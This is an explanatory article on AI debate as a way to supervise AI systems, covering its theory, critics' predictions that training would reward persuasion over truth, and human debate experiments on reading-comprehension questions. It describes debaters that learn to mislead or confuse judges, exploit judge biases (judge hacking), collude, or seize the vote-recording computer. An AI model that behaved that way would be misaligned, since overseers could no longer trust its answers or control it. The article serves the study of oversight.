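# The prediction that AI debate would reward persuasion over truth

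## How AI debate works and how winning can part from being right

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI. The systems play the game repeatedly and are rewarded for winning, in the hope that honest argument turns out to be the best way to win. Critics predicted that systems rewarded for winning would learn to persuade judges whether or not their answers were right.

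### Why anyone wants it

Developers commonly teach a language model good behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, even if they couldn't do the work themselves. Someone who can't program a robot to do a backflip, for example, can still see whether it did one. But when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice, the ratings reward whatever looks right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that RLHF then trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

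Such tasks are now common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up only the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also lists summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Developers need a judge for these tasks because they have no answer key to train on.

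In debate, a second AI supplies the expertise the judge lacks. It is as capable as the first and has a strong incentive to find fault with the first's arguments. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a lay summary published with the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The jurors lack the experts' knowledge but may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

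### The game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater's training maximizes its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". Recent versions often replace the two answers with one answer and an attack on it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticizes the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solver should win. If the solver gets six votes, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The reward otherwise includes only penalties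 for bad formatting and excess length, so the votes are its only measure of the argument's quality.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge can decide without seeing a full comparison of Alaska and Bali because each debater has an incentive to raise the point most damaging to the other. When both debaters are strong, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Similarly, a beginner at Go who cannot evaluate any one move can still learn which of two masters is better by watching them finish a game and counting the score.

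Once training is over, the debate itself is optional. The system can simply state its answer, having learned which answers survive attack.

### The honesty assumption

The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope that at equilibrium (where neither debater could win more by changing its strategy) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present this as an empirical claim that could be false for a given judge and kind of question.

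"AI Safety via Debate" offered only a small amount of evidence. In one test, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar each declared a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. In an informal game, people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest side usually won. Both games favor the honest side in one respect, because a revealed pixel cannot be faked and the judge therefore always has some hard evidence.

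Theory gives a clearer picture of when a lie is easy to refute. The 2018 paper proves that, with perfect play and debaters of unlimited computing power, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. A judge who checks one system's answer, with no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, a class computer scientists believe is much smaller. Real debaters have limited computing power, though, and later work has tried to extend the result to them.

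In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that two thirds of published studies support it. The judge cannot read them all. Suppose Alice is lying and no more than half support it. Then she has misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is at least a quarter of those she listed as supportive (1/6 divided by 2/3). If Bob draws one study at random from her list, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie, which the judge can confirm by reading that study alone. Ten such draws catch her about 94% of the time.

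Suppose Alice claims that 50 studies out of 99 support her. One misreported study would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he shows this. The researchers prove that under this rule honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does.

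The rule is meant to handle what researchers call obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines these as arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. The honest debater may then be unable to point to a specific flaw, and lying becomes easier than refuting a lie.

The proofs also do not establish that the judge is competent. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a verdict on each small claim, and show that debate can use those verdicts to answer a large question. Buhl and colleagues list the quality of the verdicts among the assumptions that a developer would have to defend.

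### Where winning parts from being right

The reward depends only on the judge's verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) says that debaters have no motive to be truthful apart from the judge's decisions. Training debaters to win therefore trains them to be truthful if judges reliably favour true arguments, but if judges favour arguments that are long, confident or flattering to their existing beliefs, debaters will learn to make those. Michael and colleagues mention tricking or confusing the judge and dragging the debate out as ways a debater might win without helping anyone reach the answer.

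The wrong side can win a debate with little malice involved, as an anecdote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, with one of them assigned to lie. The layperson sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected.

The same article describes debate as an amplifier. Debate helps a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once someone exposes it to reach better answers than they could alone, but it gives a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice better arguments for that prejudice. The article suggests that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it harms, though it acknowledges that this is an intuition. The debaters must also be roughly equal, because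 a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot answer. Self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself, mostly solves this problem.

### Measuring persuasion and truth separately

In the original game, each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, the experimenters instead choose questions with known answers and assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. They do this because if both debaters chose the truth, they couldn't learn how well a lie would have done. The result matters for training because a debater that is free to choose its answer and rewarded only for winning will drift toward whichever kind of answer wins more often.

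Three measures recur in the experiments. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. *Persuasiveness* is how often judges side with a debater, measured without knowing which answer is correct. For fairness, experimenters have each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and average the results. *Truth advantage* is how much more often a debater wins when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one.

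Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tied the three together with the Elo rating, a measure of relative skill from chess. A debater with rating E₁ beats a debater with rating E₂ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Khan and colleagues gave each debater two such ratings, one for matches in which it argues for the right answer and one for matches in which it argues for the wrong answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct exactly when the copy with the right answer wins. So

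$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{wrong}}-E_{\text{right}})/400}}$$

and the truth advantage, in rating points, is the gap E_right − E_wrong. A gap of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a coin toss. A gap of 100 gives 64%, and 200 gives 76%. A gap of −100, where the model argues better for falsehoods, gives 36%, so the judge would do better to flip a coin than to listen.

The formula uses only the gap. As an invented example, suppose a debater is rated 1100 when right and 1000 when wrong, and some kind of optimization makes it more persuasive.

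| | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1100 | 1000 | 100 | 64% |
| Both ratings rise equally | 1400 | 1300 | 100 | 64% |
| The "right" rating rises more | 1400 | 1200 | 200 | 76% |
| The "wrong" rating rises more | 1300 | 1400 | −100 | 36% |

Each of the three optimized debaters would beat the original in more than three quarters of their matches, averaged over both sides, so all three are clearly more persuasive. But one is useless to the judge, one is helpful and one is disastrous. The dispute over debate is therefore about how optimization changes the gap, and an increase in persuasiveness alone isn't enough to settle it.

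The gap is also an average over many questions. A model could have a large positive gap overall but a negative one on questions where its judges believe something false before reading any argument. Training on such a mix of questions would reward honesty on most of them and dishonesty on the rest.

### Consultancy, the game with one player

To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which an AI that knows more than its supervisor argues for something false half the time.

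The arithmetic is different here. The judge is correct when a consultant with the right answer wins, and also when a consultant with the wrong answer loses. Since each case comes up half the time,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\text{win rate when right}-\text{win rate when wrong}}{2}$$

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and wins 90% of the time when right and 70% when wrong, the judge is correct 60% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and wins 98% and 94% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 52%. If it always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%, because winning no longer indicates whether it is right. Accuracy is limited well before that point. If a consultant wins 80% of its cases overall, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 70%, even if the consultant loses only when it is wrong.

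The same formula holds when a model debates its own copy, but there the two win rates must add up to 100%, since every win for the right answer is a loss for the wrong one. Because the two rates cannot rise together, persuasiveness does not cap the judge's accuracy as it does in consultancy, and debaters of any strength could in principle bring it to 100%. Accuracy can also fall further than in consultancy. A perfectly persuasive consultant can at worst make the judge's verdict worthless, while debaters who argue better for falsehoods can push accuracy toward zero.

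Consultancy is arguably too easy for debate to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that it can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would never have given. Part of debate's advantage may also come from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests for this with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. Any advantage debate still has over double consultancy measures what refutation adds.

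Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, goes further and lets the AI choose which answer to defend, while training it to be as convincing as possible. If a coin flip decides which answer the AI defends, and the AI always persuades the judge, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the AI chooses for itself and picks the right answer 90% of the time, the judge is also right 90% of the time, despite being no better at judging.

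## Who predicted that persuasion would win, and why

Few of debate's critics made a forecast that an experiment could settle. Most described how the method could fail without saying how likely that was, and debate's inventors were among the first to do this.

### The inventors' own worries

In 2018, Irving and colleagues gave several reasons to worry that persuasion would win. The first was that people may believe whatever they want to hear. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge does not accept. People are prone to belief bias, meaning that they rate an argument by how well it fits what they already think and pay less attention to its logic.

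In an invented example, the judge thinks that heavy things always fall faster than light ones. Alice says that a hammer dropped on the Moon will land before a feather. Bob replies that without air everything falls at the same rate. Bob's reply sounds stranger to this judge than Alice's claim, and Alice gains nothing by conceding that he is right. Bob has to spend his remaining turns defending his premise, and he may run out before the judge is convinced.

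Moral questions could be even harder. Irving and colleagues granted that someone might trust debate to tell cats from dogs but still doubt it on a complex moral question, where the judge's first feelings may be wrong and hard to change. To test this, they proposed picking a subject on which unaided people show a bias, running debates of one, two or three steps, and seeing whether the bias shrinks.

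They also worried about the rule that a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Judges may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Alice should win, but the judge may still believe the powerful one. In debating contests between people, a team is penalized for each argument it leaves unanswered, which rewards making more points than the other side has time to answer. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, brought up high-school debate in 2020 when discussing debate as a training signal. The single-refutation rule removes the incentive to make as many points as possible, provided judges follow it.

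Training could go wrong even with a good judge. Irving and colleagues describe debaters that learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying by chance. Debaters could also be overconfident. A debater is supposed to admit when a question is too hard, and if it claims to know the answer anyway, its opponent is supposed to punish it by showing that the claim is unjustified. If the opponent can't do this convincingly, the developers may never find out.

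Despite these concerns, Irving and colleagues gave a reason for optimism about persuasion. Debaters choose their own answers, unlike a lawyer with a client to defend, so the game doesn't specifically reward fooling the judge. The judge can also be told to punish any misleading statement that the other side exposes, even one that doesn't decide the question. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would then convince the judge by bringing out subtle points rather than through "misleading salesmanship", but that still depends on which of the two the judge finds more convincing.

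### Confusing the judge without lying

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey formalized some of these worries in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). They proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, the one a debater would give if it cared only about winning. In their simplest model, feature debate, the world is a list of hidden facts and the debaters take turns revealing facts to the judge. The debaters cannot reveal false facts, but Kovařík and Carey still found incentives to confuse the judge and to stall.

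Suppose a factory has taken ten pollution readings, six of them above the legal limit, and two debaters disagree about whether most of the readings exceed it. Each turn, the honest debater reveals a reading above the limit and the dishonest one reveals a reading below it. After three turns each, the judge has seen three readings on either side and learned nothing about the answer. With five turns each, the dishonest debater runs out of helpful readings after four and loses. The dishonest debater therefore benefits from ending the debate early or filling it with something irrelevant.

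The claim that some combinations of question, judge and debate length reward confusion is narrower than the prediction that persuasion beats truth. In the factory case, a longer debate removes that reward. How often real questions resemble the factory case has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the model.

### Yudkowsky's coin flips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the best-known pessimists about AI, has made a broader objection. He and Irving argued for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) opens with a survey in which each man stated beliefs and the other raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky suspected that current human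 institutions cannot achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, and Irving signalled high disagreement.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay he published in September, wrote up the point about debate on which he had pressed Irving hardest. He starts from the assumption that people will misjudge an AI's plan for aligning a superintelligence if they assess it directly. Having AIs debate the plan is meant to help. But people misjudge competing arguments too, and they tend to make the same mistakes as one another. (He also thinks the debaters might collude, which is a separate problem.)

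If every judge flipped a coin, he says, debate wouldn't produce correct answers. He then asks what property judges need that coin flips lack, if it isn't statistically unbiased judgment. He argues that any method for getting reliable answers from unreliable parts assumes at some point that the parts' errors scatter and cancel out, and he thinks human errors often don't.

In the essay, Yudkowsky explains why he regards this as more than a technical corner case. On a mailing list in the 1990s, an inventor described a spaceship drive that would produce thrust without pushing anything backwards. When others found the flaw, he said he had designed "compensators" to get round it, and that a spreadsheet he wouldn't share proved they worked. Yudkowsky says nobody needed to see the spreadsheet. Every known interaction between parts conserves momentum, so any arrangement of those parts does too, however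 intricate, just as a long column of zeros adds up to zero. An inventor who had solved the problem could point to the one step where the usual reasoning fails.

He wants the same from anyone who proposes debate. The title comes from Aesop's fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat and an old mouse asks who will do it. A plan like theirs is worthless until someone can answer that question.

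A commenter, cousin_it, replied that people are entitled to ask which step breaks the rule only if they can name the rule. Conservation of momentum is such a rule, but it is less obvious that judging error is conserved. Yudkowsky concedes that people can unfairly demand too simple an argument, as when an opponent of evolution asks for the exact moment a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. So it matters how close Yudkowsky's objection comes to being a law, and for the simplest way of combining judges it comes very close.

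### What more judges can fix

Suppose three judges vote, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Voting has raised accuracy from 70% to 78%. Now suppose that each is right only 40% of the time:

$$0.4^3 + 3(0.4^2)(0.6) = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352$$

The majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one judge. More judges make both effects stronger. With 101 judges, the first majority is almost always right, and the second is right about 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked this out for juries in 1785. If each judge has exactly a 50% chance of being right, the number of judges makes no difference.

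Average accuracy above 50% is no protection either, because judges can make the same mistakes. In the last column below, the judges each average 70%, but they are right 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 40% of the time on the other four, where a common misconception misleads them.

| Number of judges | Each is right 70% of the time on every question | Each averages 70%, with a shared misconception on four questions in ten |
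|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99% | 61% |

The large panel does worse than a single judge. It is nearly always right on the six questions and nearly always wrong on the four. From the judges' average accuracy alone, one would expect the large panel to do better.

The same problem arises when AI models are the judges. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends discounting the opinions of AI judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that a group of near-copies can't outvote the rest of the panel. Discounting can't help when every judge on the panel has the same blind spot, a limit that later experiments with panels tested.

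On the coin-flip question, the arithmetic requires that each judge be right more often than wrong on the particular question asked, and that the judges' errors not be too closely correlated. A reply to the essay makes much the same point, that a verdict has to be evidence about the truth, and a coin flip is perfectly unbiased but isn't evidence of anything. Yudkowsky would hardly dispute this. He accepts that one can build an accurate judge out of fallible ones if the majority is always right, but he objects that the majority of people is sometimes wrong.

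### Why debate is more than a vote

The case for debate rests on letting the debaters change the question the judges answer, which is fixed in a vote. In the earlier example of the published studies, a hundred judges would have been no better than one at checking Alice's claim, but Bob helped by narrowing the dispute to a single study. Debate can work even if all the judges are wrong about the large question, as long as they are right about the small one that the honest debater steers them to.

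One commenter found it odd that a defender of debate would accept Yudkowsky's premise at all, since debate depends on there being informative replies somewhere among the possible exchanges. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection in his essay. He doubts that there is always a clever way to re-ask a question so that judges get most of the versions right. If he is right, some falsehoods will survive any reply an honest debater could make. The disagreement is then about how many such falsehoods there are and how easily a debater can find them.

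Training could reward persuasion over truth even if judges could be fooled by only a few false claims. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that judges would accept 2% of false claims whatever the opponent replied. Debate would then work against 98% of false claims picked at random, but a debater in training can try many claims and learn which ones win. If it tries 100 unrelated false claims, the chance that at least one belongs to the 2% is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the reward then trains it to make more claims of that kind. Yudkowsky describes the same effect, the optimizer's curse, in people who design complicated plans. People who try many candidates and keep the one that looks best tend to pick one they have overestimated.

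The 2018 digit experiment is a small example of how debaters searching for a win find the judge's weak spots. When Irving and colleagues showed the judge, an image classifier, six pixels chosen at random, its mistakes were spread fairly haphazardly over the digits. When debaters chose the pixels, the liar's successes clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

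That result partly supports both camps. Competition made the remaining errors more systematic, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, but the judge was still right far more often than with random pixels, because the honest debater was searching too. Irving and colleagues had a likely explanation for the weak spots. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit, so nobody could disprove an 8 by showing a blank where one of its strokes should be. A better rule might have fixed this, but the missing rule would be much harder to identify with human judges and arguments in ordinary language.

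Debate can't settle some questions, whatever the protocol. Yudkowsky asks why debate couldn't also reveal the length of the Emperor of China's nose to judges who have never seen the Emperor. Irving and colleagues made nearly the same point in 2018, when they wrote that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Both sides therefore agree that debate needs information about the world, either from evidence that debaters can't fake or from small judgments that the judge gets right.

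### The essay contest

Yudkowsky cites a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, as evidence that groups of people fail as judges. By his account, the organisation's standard view at the time gave 2050 as the median date for artificial general intelligence and put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. It offered $50,000 in prizes for essays that disputed these figures, and all the prizes went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risks. Yudkowsky says that another essay had already laid out why 2050 was too late, and that its reasons have proved almost entirely correct.

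He compares debate to the method of medieval scholars, who argued from texts and logic. Some of them were surely right about things that others got wrong, but he thinks the rest couldn't tell who was right. Science did better because experiments eventually produced evidence too strong for the majority to ignore. Debate about superintelligence would lack that evidence, since nobody can safely run the experiment first. To work with human judges, a debate protocol would therefore have to make the scholastic method succeed where he thinks it has always failed.

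The contest is weaker evidence than this suggests. It is one case, and Yudkowsky's own side lost it. More importantly, the essay contest wasn't a debate, because nobody cross-examined the winning entries in front of the judges and no opponent was rewarded for finding the worst flaw in each. In the terms used for AI experiments, it was closer to a set of consultancies. It does show that informed judges can prefer what turns out to be the worse argument, but it is little evidence of whether a skilled opponent could have changed their minds.

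One of several commenters who raised similar points observed that mathematics mostly relies on the scholastic method and does well enough, although parts of it are far from any demonstration that could settle a dispute. The commenter added that people who reject a correct argument may not have heard the version that would have convinced them. Someone else might have presented it differently, or first addressed whatever kept them from accepting it. People have historically received no credit for that kind of teaching, so many scientists were right but nobody believed them. The commenter thought AI debaters would have every incentive to be good teachers as well as good scientists, but still didn't expect debate to work.

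Another commenter brought up Ajeya Cotra's report, which was behind Open Philanthropy's forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, praised that report and then shifted its distribution towards earlier dates. The commenter wondered whether debate might start to bring out the truth once a judge is capable enough, as presumably happens in mathematics. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had suggested this threshold in 2019.

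### Who would be the judge?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the most developed reply. He is also sceptical of debate but thinks this objection can be answered. He agrees that debate fails if the judge is a person of average discernment, but argues that every other approach fails too, because human researchers working on alignment without AI would also disagree, and someone would have to decide who was right. Byrnes therefore separates two hopes. The first is that a technical plan exists that would work in the hands of exceptionally careful and perceptive people, and the second is that such people end up making the decisions. He considers both unlikely, but thinks it is double counting to hold the second problem against debate.

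On this view, the right test assumes an unusually good judge. Byrnes admits that he can't say exactly what makes a judge good. Patience, intelligence and the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail presumably matter, but nobody knows how to measure the ability to tell a good alignment plan from a bad one. He hopes that someone who could work out an adequate plan alone, given enough time, might also be able to judge a debate about such plans, and would reach an adequate plan much faster that way. Debate might even allow a slightly less capable judge to succeed. As support, he mentions that Yudkowsky has sometimes learned things from other people's published debates.

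Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that if the funders and researchers around Open Philanthropy couldn't judge arguments about AI timelines, then neither could whoever an AI company picks to judge its debates. He expects to be a much better judge than the companies' choices, but he thinks an AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to fool him about whether it had.

The worry that a sufficiently capable AI can deceive any human applies to the best judge as much as to the average one, whereas correlated errors occur across a group of judges and one excellent judge would avoid them. The worry also needs a stronger assumption, which the argument from correlated errors doesn't establish, that the AI's skill at deceiving grows faster than an equally capable opponent's skill at exposing the deception.

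Byrnes's own main objection doesn't depend on how the judge decides. He expects AIs to be either too weak to have good ideas about aligning superintelligence or strong enough to subvert the whole setup. He had objected to debate before, in a comment on MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). An AI that can take control of the computer recording the votes doesn't need to persuade anyone. If debate fails this way, measuring judge accuracy will not reveal the problem in advance, because the debates could look fine until the debaters subvert the setup.

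### How much Irving concedes

Irving doesn't claim that debate is ready. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk, that none of the current methods for having models help supervise themselves definitely works at scale. Nobody can yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical setting. He emphasised the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the flaw. This differs from Yudkowsky's worry because even a perfectly unbiased judge would face it.

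Irving also described how training can exploit a weak standard. If developers train a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat this opponent but would lose badly to a better one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur player, noticed that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. He thinks the same thing happens whenever developers optimize long enough against a reward of limited quality. The system eventually gets good enough to distinguish the reward from real performance, and then it becomes good at earning the reward and bad at the actual task. In debate, self-play keeps the opponent improving, but the judge doesn't necessarily improve, so Irving's example suggests that problems would arise with the judge.

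Irving also has reservations about the evidence. People can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but he said current models manage only a few turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy declines. Experiments on them may therefore miss obstacles that will appear with stronger debaters, so their results, good or bad, shouldn't be taken as proof that debate is safe or that it can't be.

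In their safety case sketch, Irving, Buhl and colleagues write that debate would solve outer alignment only if it came with guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI a training goal that rewards what its developers actually want. "Good human input" is roughly the property that Yudkowsky was asking about, and he and Irving agree that debate needs it. Irving thinks researchers still have a large space of protocols to search for ones that cope with fallible people, but Yudkowsky expects such a search to turn up designs that merely hide the difficulty.

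### Four versions of the prediction

Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong. For example, a confident tone might sway judges equally whichever side uses it, which would leave the advantage of arguing for the truth unchanged. Splitting the prediction into four claims, from weakest to strongest, makes it easier to compare the arguments with experiments.

- **(a) Rhetoric can move judges.** A debater wins more often by changing its tone, confidence or length while its evidence stays the same. Experimenters can test this by altering only the presentation. Irving and colleagues' worry about emotionally powerful points is of this kind.
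- **(b) Optimizing debaters to win lowers judge accuracy.** This requires the truth advantage to shrink, so the claim is false if accuracy stays level or rises as debaters become more persuasive. Testing it takes the same judges and questions before and after the optimization.
- **(c) Training finds judge hacking before it finds truth.** Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors or biases and not by being right. The claim concerns the order in which a system learns things, so a test has to follow the reward and the true accuracy separately throughout reinforcement learning. Irving's Go program is an example of the mechanism, and a later section describes how it plays out in practice.
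- **(d) Debaters far above human level win with falsehoods.** This is the claim that matters most to Yudkowsky, and good results with weaker systems wouldn't refute it. Experimenters can approach it only indirectly, by widening the gap in knowledge or ability between debaters and judge and watching which way accuracy moves.

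## Human debaters arguing over a hidden story, 2022 and 2023

Testing these claims requires questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. Researchers at New York University (NYU) used reading comprehension questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. This made the debaters experts and the judge a layperson, and each new story recreated the gap. Researchers call this design information asymmetry.

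The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset meant for testing whether language models can follow long texts. Paid writers read whole texts, most of them old science fiction stories, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Five people then had 45 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords, while others read it in full with no time limit. The hard subset consists of the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of the 6,737. On this subset, the majority answer from a new panel of three careful readers matched the official answer 89.1% of the time.

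For a debate, experimenters keep the right option and one tempting wrong one. Debaters can quote the story, and the judge knows that the quotations are verbatim. Each side chooses which passages to show, as debaters chose which pixels to show in the 2018 digit game. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk about the NYU work, Bowman called QuALITY the group's primary testbed for debate so far. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later reused the setup, as did the 2024 study that varied how persuasive the debaters were.

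### One and two turns of argument

The first two studies did not hide the story completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to produce arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three excerpts from the story. A writer earned 10 cents whenever their argument led a judge to the right answer and 50 cents whenever it led a judge to a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

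The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong option tempting. The excerpts raised judges' accuracy on these questions from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

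The arguments did affect individual votes. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges choosing its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra excerpt raised it by 4.2. This gives some support to version (a) of the prediction, that presentation can influence judges, although longer arguments may also have contained better reasons. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length gave neither side an advantage. Many judges also distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them, and they did no worse than the others.

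The writers in the earlier study couldn't respond to each other, which removes much of the point of a debate. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid writers to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 20%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

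The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't explain the result. Those for wrong answers scored only slightly lower, and most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were answering. Writers defending right answers mostly pointed to facts in the story, while those defending wrong answers used more varied methods, including lies and facts taken out of context.

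Michael and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Parrish's, later suggested several reasons why the arguments hadn't helped. Judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters. Debaters who know the exchange will end after one rebuttal can also make misleading claims with less risk of being challenged, and these judges couldn't ask questions. These explanations are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once in their own experiment, so nobody knows which change mattered. The 2022 results are also weak evidence about persuasion. Paid persuaders did little harm, but perhaps only because the judges were relying on the story.

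### Skilled debaters and a judge who can ask questions

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. Between February and August 2023, 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The researchers used hard questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them.

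The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer, almost always close to 50%. Each debater then submits an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns. Debaters have 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 can be quotation. The judge can ask questions, demand evidence and revise the probabilities. The judge also decides when to stop, so a debater who lies can never be sure of having the last word.

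The judge's score is

$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before the small charge for extra rounds. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, true or false, so both sides have the same incentive to persuade.

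Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where the consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimated that errors and ambiguities in the questions limited accuracy to about 92.5%.

The ten-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Its p-value was 0.04, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and adjusting for differences between judges raised it to 0.049. The researchers also didn't add consultancy until June, four months after the debates began, so the mix of participants differed between the two methods.

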